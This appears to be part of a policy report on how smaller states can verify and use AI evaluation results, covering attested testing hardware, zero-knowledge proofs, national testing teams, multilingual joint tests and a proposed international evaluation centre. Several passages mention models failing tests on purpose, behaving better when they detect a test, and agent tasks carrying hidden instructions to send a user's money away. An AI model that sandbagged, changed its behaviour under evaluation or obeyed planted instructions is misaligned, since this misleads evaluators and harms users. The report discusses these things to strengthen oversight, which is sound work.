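The protected test cost about 48 times as much as the unprotected test on a graphics chip and ran about 110 times more slowly. Most of the extra cost came from using an ordinary processor, because Amazon's protected areas did not support graphics chips. Protection itself slightly more than doubled the cost. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches the cost of the ordinary processor without protection. Schnabl and colleagues expect a protected test on a suitable graphics chip to cost perhaps five times as much as an unprotected one.

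Even the prototype is affordable for a short test. Generating 500 answers that average 200 tokens each costs $5.80 and takes about 15 hours, compared with 12 cents and eight minutes on the graphics chip. The slowdown is a bigger problem for long tests. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run attacking AISI's hardest simulated network took about 15 hours. If the model were working the whole time, the same slowdown would stretch that to about 70 days.

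Large models are also a problem. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues noted that protected graphics chips such as Nvidia's H100 could not yet work together on one model, and a frontier model normally needs many of them. A developer could submit a compressed copy, and the hardware can certify that it came from the full model. But the compressed Llama scored lower on general knowledge, partly because of the compression. A weakened copy might appear safe in a test for dangerous abilities when the full model is not.

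OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, had also used protected hardware for AI evaluation by 2023, although Schnabl and colleagues consider that system less general and harder to reproduce.

### What the signature proves

If the hardware works as intended, an attestation proves that a particular program, given particular questions and a particular model file, produced a particular score. This rules out several of the faults described earlier, such as someone changing the score afterwards or mixing up two versions of the model.

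An attestation doesn't prove that the test was any good. A developer and a friendly evaluator could agree on easy questions and still get a valid signature. The hardware also can't detect a model that fails on purpose, or a tester who gave up after one attempt. Because only an overall score is published, a government gets a summary that is much harder to fake, but officials still can't read the transcripts to see why the model failed.

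The government may not know what questions the test contained. The log contains a hash of the questions, which is meaningless to someone who has never seen them. The evaluator could publish the questions once it stops using them. Anyone could then calculate their hash, compare it with the one in the log, and see whether an old score came from a serious test. Until then, the government has to trust the evaluator or regulator that approved the questions.

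The attestation also doesn't show that the company sells the model it submitted. To address this, Schnabl and colleagues propose that the company run its public service inside protected hardware too. The hardware would compare the model's hash with the one in the log and sign every answer. A health ministry could then confirm that its doctors were using the tested model, but the company would have to pay for protected hardware to process all their questions. The proof would cover only that service, and the company could still be using a more dangerous model internally.

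### Proof without special hardware

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical way to show that a statement is true without revealing why. In an AI evaluation, the developer publishes a fingerprint of the model's parameters, then runs the test and produces a proof that a model with that fingerprint gave the test answers. A government can check the proof without seeing the parameters or having to trust a chip maker.

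In one common type of zero-knowledge proof, the developer's software turns every step of the calculation into equations and combines them into polynomials (expressions such as 3x² + 5x + 2). If any step is false, two polynomials that should be identical will differ. Two different polynomials of degree one million can have the same value at no more than a million points. If the checker compares them at a point picked at random from 2¹²⁸ possible points, the chance of missing the error is less than one in 10³². The developer also mixes in random numbers so that the values it sends the checker reveal nothing about the model's parameters.

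The difficulty is the size of the calculation. An 8-billion-parameter model performs roughly 8 billion multiplications for every token, and the proof has to cover all of them. Schnabl and colleagues describe zkML, a system from 2024, as orders of magnitude slower. zkLLM, also from 2024, could prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model in just under 15 minutes. At that rate, 500 runs would take about five days. Newer systems may be faster, but frontier models are probably many times larger.

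Zero-knowledge proofs also protect less than secure hardware does. The evaluator can't keep its questions secret, because the developer has to see them to run the model on them. The evaluator can stop the developer from training that model on the questions by sending them only after the developer has published the model's fingerprint, but it will need new questions for the next model. If the test is badly chosen, a proof of the result is no more informative than an attestation.

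### Who has to trust the chip maker?

Secure hardware requires everyone involved to trust the company that makes it. A flaw could expose the developer's model or the evaluator's questions, and anyone who obtained the signing key could give the government a false score. In the Cambridge prototype that company is Amazon, which has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, so a government checking an Anthropic model this way would be relying on one of Anthropic's investors.

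The main alternatives come from Intel, AMD and Nvidia, which are also American, so they may not reassure a government that worries about pressure from Washington. The hardware also has technical weaknesses, and Schnabl and colleagues cite three published types of attack on it. Their design lets the maker's customers stop accepting a version of the software once someone finds a flaw, but results signed before then may be false.

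One remedy is to run the same test on hardware from several makers. A government could then accept a score if it trusted any one of the makers, and a forger would have to break every system to be sure of deceiving everyone. But a thief needs to break only one system to steal the model, so each additional system increases the risk of theft. The government would therefore want more systems than the developer would.

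A small state could check a signature by itself in seconds, using a laptop and free software. It would download the attestation from the public log, verify the signature with the maker's public key, and compare the hashes. A good programmer could also rebuild the test environment from its published source code to confirm that it matched the signed version. Neither check would show whether the chip was sound or whether someone had misused the maker's key.

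The December cryptography findings may add another weakness. The prototype uses elliptic-curve keys to protect the model and questions on their way into the hardware. If Prince's advice is right, someone who could exploit the findings might be able to read both, and to forge any attestation signed with an elliptic-curve key. Schnabl and colleagues suggested that real systems could use post-quantum methods instead, and governments that plan to rely on such records for years should insist on them.

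## What skills and equipment would let a government use AI evaluation results?

A government could use most AI evaluation results well with about five people and a modest computing budget, even without access to unreleased models. The team would have to read evaluation reports, question their methods, repeat part of the work and advise ministries on the findings. Joint tests by the international network of AI institutes show that a small institute can contribute a lot, especially in its own languages.

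### A national team of five

The right size is a matter of judgement, but fewer than five people would struggle to cover the work:

- A lead evaluator with good statistics reads the reports and puts questions to whoever wrote them.
- A software engineer runs tests and manages the computing.
- A security analyst, perhaps on loan from the national cybersecurity agency, follows transcripts of attacks step by step.
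- A language specialist finds native speakers to translate prompts and grade answers.
- A policy adviser who knows how ministries buy software and set budgets writes the advice.

The team can borrow a virologist or a bank supervisor when a report requires their expertise. Australia similarly drew on researchers from Data61, part of its national science agency, for a joint test in 2025, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Each member should also learn a colleague's job so that the team can carry on when someone leaves.

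France's AI institute advises evaluators with few resources to start with the decision, identifying who will make it and what result would change it, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). A team that knows its health ministry is choosing between two AI assistants for hospitals can skip most of a 244-page report and look for the tests on patient data.

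Officials often need only basic statistics to question an evaluation's methods. Suppose a model behaves safely in 46% of 150 English tasks and 40% of 150 Kiswahili tasks. Each figure has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. An official who didn't understand margins of error might demand a fix for a language problem that doesn't exist.

Subject knowledge can matter more than computing. Adan and colleagues describe a Kenyan critique of HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, based only on public documents. The critics objected that HealthBench relied on expert opinion over stronger evidence, gave too little coverage to tropical diseases and assumed Western clinical practice. A health ministry that read this critique would know that a high HealthBench score is weak evidence that a model would perform well in a malaria ward.

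New evaluators can also get written guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), the name the network of AI institutes adopted in December 2025. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends starting with automated tests from public collections, avoiding tests so easy that every good model gets nearly full marks, and watching for questions that may have leaked into training data. The guide doesn't cover how to interpret results, which is what a government without frontier AI developers most needs to do. It also leaves out tests of safeguards, trials with human participants and most of what is specific to testing AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks).

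Most of the team's work needs no special access:

| Task | Access it requires |
|---|---|
| Reading a report and advising ministries | The report |
| Questioning the methods | The report and someone at the institute who will answer |
| Regrading a model's answers | The transcripts |
| Repeating a public test on an open-weight model | None beyond the download |
| Testing a closed product in a local language | An ordinary paid account |
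| Testing a closed model before release or with its safeguards off | The developer's agreement |

The advice can fit on a page. It should include the version tested, the date, a recommended action, and what new result would change the recommendation.

### Three joint tests

The network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The UK took over as coordinator when the network changed its name, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The network has published three joint tests, and Adan and colleagues had found no later tests by October 2026.

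| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | The US, UK and Singapore, with input from other members | All ten members, though the US only helped analyse the hacking tests | All except the US |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Two unnamed models as agents, two as graders, and two more for hacking |
| Languages | 14 | 10 | 9 |
| Tasks | School maths, reading and general knowledge | Over 6,000 translated prompts on crime, privacy, copyright and evading safeguards, plus hacking | 156 tasks per language on fraud and leaks of private data, plus hacking |

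In the pilot, three institutes gave one model the same school maths problems. Singapore first measured a score of 89.9%, the UK 94.8% and the US 96.4% (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The institutes compared their code and records and traced the differences in scores to how their programs extracted answers and how long they allowed answers to be. After the correction, Singapore's score was 96.2%.

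A reading test produced a larger gap for a different reason. The model scored 82.7 out of 100 in the US test and 73.3 in the UK test, mainly because the US team had asked it to reason step by step and spent longer improving the prompts. Neither score was wrong, so a government that receives conflicting results from two institutes should ask for the prompts and settings before concluding that either institute is careless or dishonest.

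The second exercise tested whether safeguards work in languages other than English. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, report that human graders found an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The models tended to do slightly worse in other languages than in English, except on privacy, where they did worse in English. Safeguards were weakest against deliberate attempts to get round them.

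AI graders also marked the answers, and in six of the ten languages they disagreed with humans more than 5% of the time, including 18.9% in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. The AI graders' most common mistake was to pass an answer that opened with a warning but then gave harmful help. For example, one prompt asked whether the user could run a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man. The AI grader accepted an answer that mentioned the legal issues but also explained what the test would need, which the human grader did not accept.

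The UK led a hacking strand in the same exercise. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) records that France supplied its own hacking test, while Japan and South Korea translated hacking tasks to see whether a model's skills changed with the language.

### When AI grades AI

The third exercise tested agents. Tasks included a request to find a fake passport and an innocent request to read a file containing a hidden instruction to send the user's money away. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two agents passed about 46% and 23% of their tasks on average. The best results in the previous exercise were about 99%.

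These figures measure more than safe behaviour. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or, on some tasks, if it couldn't work the tools. In English, agents failed about 30% of the harmless tasks for practical reasons. An official who read "46%" as "unsafe more than half the time" would therefore overstate the danger.

AI graders did worse at grading agents than conversations. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* found that one AI grader disagreed with human graders on about 23% of tasks on average, and the other on about 28%. Both were usually too lenient. In one task, a user told the agent to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and the AI graders classed the request as harmless. The second grader's developer listed only English as a supported language, which may explain some of its errors. Graders have probably improved since July 2025, but a government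 can't assume they have in its own language until native speakers check.

The rate at which an AI grader disagrees with humans also doesn't show how wrong the final score is. Suppose humans pass 40% of an agent's tasks and the grader disagrees with them on 23% of all tasks. If the grader wrongly passed every task they disagree on, the agent's score will be 63%. If it wrongly passed as many tasks as it wrongly failed, the score will be 40% and the grader will appear perfectly accurate.

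A small team can find out which is happening by regrading a random sample. About 270 tasks would be enough to estimate a disagreement rate near 23% to within five percentage points. At five minutes a task, one native speaker could regrade them in about three days.

The hacking strand gave another reason to read transcripts. Faults in the test computers affected between 13% and 40% of the tasks the two models failed. A stronger model could have worked around the faults, so the scores may have understated what the models could do. Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped analyse these transcripts.

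### What smaller members contributed

Kenya wrote ten of the roughly 80 fraud tasks in the third exercise and the simulated tools the agents needed for them. It also translated the tasks into Kiswahili and graded the answers. In the second exercise, Kenyan graders noticed that models sometimes gave a disclaimer in Kiswahili and then part of the harmful instructions. The two models' results in Kiswahili differed by up to 31 percentage points in some categories.

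A difference that large should affect which model a Kenyan ministry buys. But the published report doesn't identify which model did worse, so other governments with Kiswahili speakers, such as Tanzania's, could not use the finding to choose between the two.

Canada's work on Cantonese showed that translation alone isn't enough. One of the prompts meant to test whether a model would help a user break copyright concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian graders pointed out that the poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so helping would have been legal there. Machine translation also kept confusing Cantonese with Mandarin, and a native speaker had to make extensive corrections.

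There is no record that Kenya or Canada ran a model in these exercises. Kenya also had no documented right to repeat a test or keep using the tools afterwards. Its institute has permanent staff and a mandate lasting several years, but no documented computing resources of its own. None of the exercises is reported to have given participants access to a frontier model before its release.

Adan and colleagues propose that every participant should lead at least one part of an exercise, including the scoring, and have direct access to the models. They also want written terms lasting several years. The network found that agreeing on a single testing tool in advance saved time and made results easier to compare, which is an argument for letting one institute run everything. But Japan and Australia repeated the second exercise's tests in Japanese and Mandarin using the lead institute's settings,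 so smaller members could run their own tests without losing the common method.

### Testing models that anyone can download

Free software makes it easier to test open-weight models. The British and Singaporean institutes give away their testing programs, Inspect and Moonshot, which both include many public tests. The prompts from the second joint exercise are also free to download. A team could run the Kiswahili set on a current model within days. Developers have been able to train on those questions since 2025, so the team should add some unpublished ones.

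Many governments, but not all, can afford the equipment. In *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a 2026 brief for the Partnership on AI (a non-profit coalition of companies and civil society groups), Dias estimates that testing a medium or large model takes four to eight specialised chips with 40 to 80 gigabytes of memory each. The largest models may need dozens of chips. Renting chips from Google costs from about $500 a month for the weakest to $64,000 for the strongest.

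Memory limits which models the team can run. Eight of the bigger chips hold 640 gigabytes, but the 405 billion parameters of Llama 3.1 405B, the model in the pilot, take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. The team could make the model fit by compressing the parameters to one byte each, but it would have to report this because the network lists compression among the choices that can change a score.

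Hardware isn't always the obstacle. Adan and colleagues describe a study that analyzed fetal ultrasound scans from five African countries using a single consumer graphics card in Spain. The African hospitals supplied the scans but lacked the specialist staff and institutional backing to analyze them themselves.

With an open-weight model, a team can measure dangerous abilities without asking the developer to switch off the safeguards, because anyone with the parameters can train the refusals away. It can also test the version that a local company has adapted for hospitals or schools. If AISI publishes a score for a Chinese open-weight model, the team can check it by repeating part of the test. A close match would be a reason to trust AISI's methods on closed models too, though an evaluator might take more care over results that others can reproduce.

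Results from open-weight models always give a somewhat outdated picture of the frontier. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated a wider gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

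A government that tested Kimi in early December would learn roughly what the best public closed models could do in early September. An October hacking test of the best open-weight model would have shown what closed models could do in March or April. If hacking abilities double every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, closed models had become about two and a half times as capable at hacking by October. Unreleased models are further ahead. The team should include these dates in its advice and treat the test result as the minimum capability a well-funded attacker might have.

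Reports on closed models can also help forecast what downloadable models will be able to do. AISI showed in April that Mythos Preview could take over a small, poorly defended network. With a gap of six to seven months between closed and downloadable models, a security agency could have expected a downloadable model with similar abilities in October or November. It would have had about half a year to tighten its networks before anyone could run such a model without safeguards.

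### What capacity-building has delivered

A fair test of a programme to build evaluation skills is whether people in the countries concerned can do something afterwards that they couldn't do before. Masakhane, a network of African language researchers, passes this test because it has produced two benchmarks that any government can use. AfroBench combines tests in 64 African languages and has a public leaderboard, and IrokoBench has human translations in 17. But both projects depended on short-term grants and free computing credits, which IrokoBench had to combine from five separate sources. Neither has documented the long-term computing it would need to test each new generation of models.

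Singapore has done most of the organising in Southeast Asia. In late 2024 it brought together over 350 participants from nine Asia-Pacific countries to look for stereotypes in four models, in English and regional languages, according to Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* explains that the work was pooled because no single party can test across so many languages and cultures. The challenge produced real tests but lasted only two months.

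AI Safety Asia, a non-profit, has trained Indonesian officials. Heads of directorates took a two-day course, and the managers who carry out policy took a four-day one. The courses are long enough to teach officials what to ask about a report, but much too short to teach them how to run a test. Dias describes the courses but gives no evidence of what the officials did differently afterwards.

Pooling in Latin America is at an earlier stage. Somos Civic Lab is developing a method for officials and affected communities to probe models together and then press developers to fix the problems they find. ITS Rio, a Brazilian research institute, helped found a wider network of researchers, the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI.

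That network launched in India on 20 February 2026. Its other founders include Digital Futures Lab in India and a research centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) lists five projects for the first year:

- tests of AI in many languages
- a classification of harms related to gender
- guidance for governments buying AI
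- better evaluation methods, applied first to effects on jobs
- tests of whether AI tools help doctors

These were still plans at launch, so the network is best judged in February 2027, when its first year ends. The buying guidance could be the most useful part for a ministry, because a government that can't regulate a foreign developer can still refuse to buy from it. Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the Madras centre, warned at the launch that several AI safety networks were starting at once and should coordinate instead of competing. A small institute could easily spend more time at these networks' meetings than on testing.

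For the Partnership on AI's brief, Dias interviewed 20 practitioners in Asia, Africa and Latin America. The brief proposes that governments first work out which AI risks matter most in their country, then choose tests to match. Where technical tests are too hard, governments can start by checking a company's procedures and the qualifications of its assessors. This advice is practical, but good procedures are only indirect evidence that a model is safe.

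Dias also wants foreign governments, developers and a planned UN fund to help pay. The sums are small by rich countries' standards. India initially set aside about $2 million for AI trust and safety and Brazil about $7 million, while Canada's institute alone received $36.5 million in 2025. India's budget would easily cover a team of five, but probably not testing in all 22 of the country's official languages.

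### Local harms and frontier risks

Some officials and researchers think poorer countries should spend their limited resources on harms their citizens already face. Dias notes that in the least developed countries, hunger and ethnic violence take priority over any AI testing. Governments that do test AI have urgent local problems to address. AI-enabled hate speech and disinformation have fuelled violence in Myanmar, Sudan and Ethiopia, and criminal groups in Southeast Asia use AI for fraud. Standard tests for bias leave out caste, so Indian evaluators have had to write their own.

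At the launch in India, Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, argued that safety should include bias, misinformation and environmental damage. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example from maternal health. In some local languages, the phrase for "waters have broken" translates word for word as "thrown away water". An AI medical assistant that took the phrase literally could fail to send a woman in labour to hospital.

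These governments also have more influence over local harms than over frontier developers. A health ministry that finds this fault can refuse the product until the supplier fixes it.

But the two kinds of work overlap. The same engineer, testing tools and native speakers can serve both, much as test-ban analysts stay in practice by analysing earthquakes. A weakness in a local language may also be a frontier risk. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, points to emerging evidence that safety training can be less effective in languages with little training data, or when a prompt mixes languages. If a model refused in English to help with a nerve agent but agreed in Hausa, people everywhere would be in danger, and Nigerian testers would be among the most likely to notice.

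The evidence for this link is still limited. The joint exercise that the Forum cites covered crime, privacy, copyright and attempts to evade safeguards, but not help with weapons. In that exercise, models performed only slightly worse in other languages than in English, and the later exercise with agents found no consistent pattern across languages.

Even when governments share staff and tools, they still have to choose what to work on, because testing for caste bias takes time that could go to studying a hacking report. For most small teams, it makes sense to spend nearly all their hands-on testing on local products and languages, and have one or two people follow the frontier reports. AISI's hacking test results are useful to any government that reads them, but no foreign institute is likely to check how a hospital assistant handles questions about childbirth in Chichewa. However, if AISI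 stopped publishing, a team that had only read its reports could not replace them.

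## Could an international centre for AI evaluation work like the test-ban data centre?

A national team that studies AISI's reports learns only what AISI chooses to publish. An international centre modelled on the CTBTO's data centre in Vienna could give every government a right to the same results. This centre is a thought experiment, not an existing proposal. It would share data equally, publish standard bulletins, run tests on request, apply each member's own screening rules and train national teams. Parts of this already exist for AI. The biggest obstacle is that a developer can refuse to let anyone test its model, whereas a state that sets off a nuclear explosion can't stop it from shaking the ground.

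### What the centre would do

Under the test ban, every member can download the same recordings. The AI equivalent would be the prompts, settings, transcripts and logs of each test, which no government without a frontier developer has a right to today. Some transcripts are too dangerous to send to every member, but the centre could let all members download the harmless records and read the dangerous ones only on its own computers. The rules would be the same for American, Chinese and Barbadian officials, although the American and Chinese governments would often know more from their own testers.

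A bulletin would describe each model in a fixed format, giving the exact version, the tasks, the number of attempts, the budget, whether the safeguards were on and what the developer had removed from the results. Like the bulletins from Vienna, it would state the uncertainty of each figure without judging whether the model is safe or dangerous. For example, it might report seven successes in ten attempts. AISI and the developers already publish much of this information in different formats, and the signatories of the Paris Call have promised a standard one. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, also wants comparable evaluations and shared terminology, according to a Chinese-language news report by 谭 (2026), *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*.

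Members could also ask the centre to rerun a test, design a new one or explain a result. No government without frontier AI developers is known to have this right. If 100 members each made two requests a year, and each request took two people two weeks, the centre would need 800 person-weeks of work a year, or about 18 full-time testers. An international organisation could afford that many, but people with these skills are scarce and the most thorough tests take longer than two weeks.

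Screening results against each country's own rules would probably be the cheapest service to provide. A country whose hospitals rely on passwords alone might ask for an alert whenever a model breaks into an office network in at least one attempt in ten for under $500. A country with better defences might set its threshold at half of all attempts. A bulletin reporting three successes in ten at $200 each would trigger the first country's alert but not the second's. A short program could do this screening once results came in a standard format. No evaluation body appears to offer such a service now.

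Training is the most developed of the five functions, because the British and Singaporean institutes already give away their testing software. Governments still lack regular courses in interpreting results, and many lack computers to practise on. Participants at a November 2026 AI safety summit in Barbados proposed regional pools of AI chips to give countries a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

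### A question about a power grid

Suppose a small island state has one electricity company with one control room. (The state, the model and the results are invented.) The centre reports in a bulletin that a new model took over a simulated office network in six of ten runs, which sets off the island's alert. The test included no industrial equipment, so the island's national team can't tell from the bulletin whether the model could cause a blackout. They ask the centre whether the model could get from the company's office network into the control software and open a circuit breaker. The energy minister has to decide whether to pay for a separate network for the control room this year.

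Nobody wants to run this test on the real grid, so the company's engineers and the centre's staff build a copy of it, with the same version of the control software and simulated substations. They need permission from the software's maker, which may worry about what the test will reveal.

The developer agrees to provide the model with its safeguards off. But the model runs on the developer's servers, so everything it reads on the copied network passes through them, and the island could be showing a foreign company how to break into its grid. Secure hardware might eventually keep the developer from seeing this data, but the Cambridge prototype was far too slow for such a long test. For now, the developer would have to promise to delete its logs, and the engineers would leave real passwords and addresses out of the copy.

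The model never opens a breaker in the first 20 runs, but the minister can't conclude from this that it is unable to. If a model succeeds with probability p on each run, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that succeeds 14% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing all 20 runs. To rule out a success rate above 1% with 95% confidence, the centre would need about 300 runs. At $168 each, the median price in AISI's hardest network test, they would cost about $50,000.

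The transcripts are more useful than hundreds of extra runs. They show that in three of the 20 runs, the model reached the computer that links the offices to the control room, then ran out of budget. The centre does ten more runs with five times the budget, and the model opens a breaker in two of them. Both times it gets in through a remote login the company keeps for a maintenance contractor.

The company can close that login in a day. The centre repeats the test on the corrected copy, and the model fails 30 times in a row at the higher budget. The model's true success rate could still be nearly 10%, so the minister also pays for the separate network and has staff practise running the grid by hand.

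The centre then has to decide what to tell its other members. Under the test ban, every member can see an expert analysis that one member requested. Here, sharing the analysis this widely would give every government a plan for attacking the island's grid. The centre should send the full transcripts only to the island, and send the software's maker only the parts that concern its product. It could warn other members about remote logins immediately, and give them details of any flaw in the software after the maker has fixed it.

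A government could also abuse the service by asking about software that its rival's grid uses and its own doesn't. The centre would have to check that the member runs the software it asks about, but this wouldn't prevent abuse if both rivals had bought the same product.

### Testing without permission

The island got its answer because the developer cooperated. The test-ban network needs much less cooperation from the state it monitors, since a station in Kazakhstan can record a tremor in China. This is unusual even in nuclear arms control. The other agreements Baker reviews, on nuclear materials and missiles, rely on inspections, intelligence and what states declare.

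An AI centre would resemble the IAEA more than the CTBTO in how it gets access to models. But states let IAEA inspectors measure their nuclear material partly because the agency promises not to pass the measurements on. A developer might similarly let a centre examine its model only if the results stayed confidential, and then states would not have equal access to them. The OPCW shared its inspection report widely in the Salisbury case, but only because Britain, whose territory it was inspecting, wanted other governments to see it.

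The centre would depend less on permission if it bought ordinary accounts and tested the public version of a model from the day it goes on sale. It could also test open-weight models, which requires no permission. If an open-weight model from six months ago can open the island's breakers, the newest closed model very likely can too, and the minister knows enough to act. The minister learns much less about the newer model if the older one fails.

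Laws could also make testing a condition of sale. None of these measures would cover a model that a company uses only internally or, like Mythos 5.1, offers only in its own country. Covering those models would require an agreement between the states that host the developers, with some way of checking that nobody was hiding a model, because no change in the centre's design would be enough.

### Results that expire

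An explosion happens once and its recordings stay the same, so Kitov could search the June 2020 recordings with a more sensitive method nearly six years later. But a test of an AI model describes one version with a particular set of tools and budget, and in the island's case the answer changed as soon as the budget rose.

A careful centre could deal with much of this. It could report success rates at several budgets, put an expiry date on every bulletin and repeat its main tests after each update. It could also ask developers to keep a frozen copy of every version it had tested, so that testers could retest it with better methods. These measures would cost money, and the frozen copies would need strong protection against theft, but none of the measures requires new science.

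A harder problem is that the science of AI testing is unsettled. Seismologists can roughly estimate an explosion's yield from the strength of its signal, but nobody has a comparable formula for turning a score on a simulated network into the chance of a real blackout. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that many important properties of AI systems may remain impossible to verify, even if testers can run the right model securely. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* similarly argues that even if treaty inspectors could prove that a model scores below some limit, someone would still have to work out whether a low score means low risk.

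The centre could run competing methods and publish where the results differ, much as the four seismic centres compared their lists in 1991. Governments would then know how uncertain a result was. They would still have to act on it, whereas the seismologists had twenty years to improve their methods before a treaty relied on them.

A model may also behave better when it detects a test, whereas rock behaves the same whether or not anyone is measuring it. The centre could check for this by comparing its results with records of ordinary use, but normally only the developer has those records.

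### A few companies instead of many stations

The test-ban network is designed to have 321 monitoring stations in many countries, so it can lose several and still work. Many states also contribute something the others need. Frontier models, however, belong to a handful of companies in two countries. If one of these companies stopped cooperating, an AI evaluation centre could lose nearly all its advance information on some of the most capable models.

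Regional testing sites would only partly make up for this. They would spread skills and computers, and a site in Nairobi could test models in Kiswahili better than one in Vienna. But the closed models would still be on the same few companies' servers.

But the victims of AI attacks are all over the world, and their records don't belong to the developers. A bank in Barbados, a hospital in Peru and a power company in Ghana keep logs of attempts to break into their systems. If members sent such logs to the centre in a common format, its analysts could notice within days that the same unusual method had appeared in several countries. This may be the closest AI equivalent to a seismic network, because every member could contribute without a developer's permission. Xinhua reported that Guterres, speaking in Barbados, similarly called for more openness about serious incidents and near misses so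 that countries could learn from one another.

Most incident reports arrive after an attack has begun, and investigators may be unable to tell from a log which model the attacker used, or whether the attacker used one at all. Banks are also reluctant to admit breaches. A centre that collected only incident reports could warn its members about attacks already under way, but it couldn't tell them what upcoming models will be able to do.

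### What verification proposals offer other states

Most work on verifying AI agreements focuses on the United States and China. Scher and Thiergart suggest reading their report as an explanation of how those two governments could check each other. They also note that verification becomes easier when AI chips are concentrated in fewer places, for example through export controls, because fewer governments have to take part. This helps the negotiators but leaves every other government with less bargaining power.

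*Verifying International Agreements on AI* pays more attention to outsiders. It sets out six ways to check compliance:

- security features inside AI chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, a data centre's use of power
- whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The paper acknowledges that findings from national intelligence are harder for third parties to verify, and small states gather little intelligence themselves. It also warns that careless verification could concentrate information and power, and suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. A state without frontier AI developers could be one of those parties, though the paper's summary doesn't specify who they should be.

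The fullest treaty text comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that considers AI much smarter than humans a threat to human survival. Their draft would ban the largest training runs and require monitoring of nearly all large groups of AI chips. A technical body would coordinate the checks under an Executive Council whose only initial members would be the United States and China.

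The draft treats those two states and all the others very differently:

| | Test-ban treaty, every member | 2025 draft, US and China | 2025 draft, other parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring data | Access to all data that reaches Vienna | Everything the technical body receives or produces | No general right |
| Results and analysis | Free standard bulletins | Everything, unfiltered | A summary of model tests, if the technical body chooses |
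| Inspections | Can request one, and a council of member states decides | Can request one, and either can block it | Can request one, but have no vote |
| Funding | All members pay, on the UN scale | The council's members pay | Nothing |

The draft says that the technical body "may provide a summary of the test results" for AI models to the parties. Its head may also release details to governments or the public if this could be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. Neither clause entitles states to this information. The Executive Council can invite states of its choosing to its discussions and show them sensitive information. A party that suspects another of cheating can demand an explanation within five days and ask for an inspection. The inspectors then report to the council, and the draft doesn't guarantee that the party that asked will see their findings.

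The gap matters most when force is involved. The draft allows a party, as a last resort, to sabotage or bomb facilities if it has credible evidence that they are being used to develop superintelligence. Other parties agree not to retaliate if the action is measured. The attacker must publish its purpose, targets and conditions for stopping, but it need not publish its evidence. A small state might therefore have to accept an attack on a data centre, possibly on its own soil, without any right to see the evidence behind it. Governments were in a similar position when Colin Powell presented the American case against Iraq in 2003, except that they had not agreed in advance to accept the result.

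Scher and colleagues justify this design by arguing that the agreement is impossible without the United States and China, that each will insist on analysing the evidence itself, and that a small council can change the rules quickly as AI advances. Sharing the evidence widely would also be dangerous in some cases, because the training code that states would have to submit could help someone build a more capable AI.

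This is a good reason to protect the code but a much weaker reason to withhold conclusions, because the technical body could tell every party whether a country's chips matched its declaration without revealing anything about how to train a model. Three changes would bring the draft much closer to the test ban. The technical body would have to send every party a summary of its compliance findings and model tests, a state that requested an inspection would receive the result, and anyone who used force would have to show the other parties the evidence. Scher and colleagues present the text as an example and expect governments to negotiate the details, so these changes would not conflict with its purpose.

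### Why frontier states and companies might agree

A frontier state that wants other countries to follow safety rules has to offer them something in return. A government without frontier developers may suspect that the rules mainly protect the leaders' advantage, and decide to ignore them. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) discusses "Grand Bargain" agreements, in which states get access to AI's benefits if they accept rules on its risks. The model is Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that promoted civilian nuclear technology. The benefits discussed in the paper are computing power, AI systems and money. Test results would be much cheaper to share, but also less attractive. Few governments would join a treaty for test results alone.

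The superintelligence draft offers a stronger incentive to join, since normally only its parties could buy AI chips. A treaty could give its members both the right to buy chips and equal access to the findings.

Warnings about incidents may be the easiest information to agree to share, because the sender benefits too. Dennis and colleagues point out that the United States shares satellite tracking data with other governments, including China's, to prevent collisions. A developer would likewise want to hear from a bank in Barbados that someone is using its model to steal money. Countries without frontier developers could trade such reports for early warnings about new models.

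Companies might also want the credibility, since a favourable result from a centre that Brazil, India and Kenya help run would carry more weight with those governments than one from an assessor the company chose. Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy had earned trust because governments held their makers to account, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

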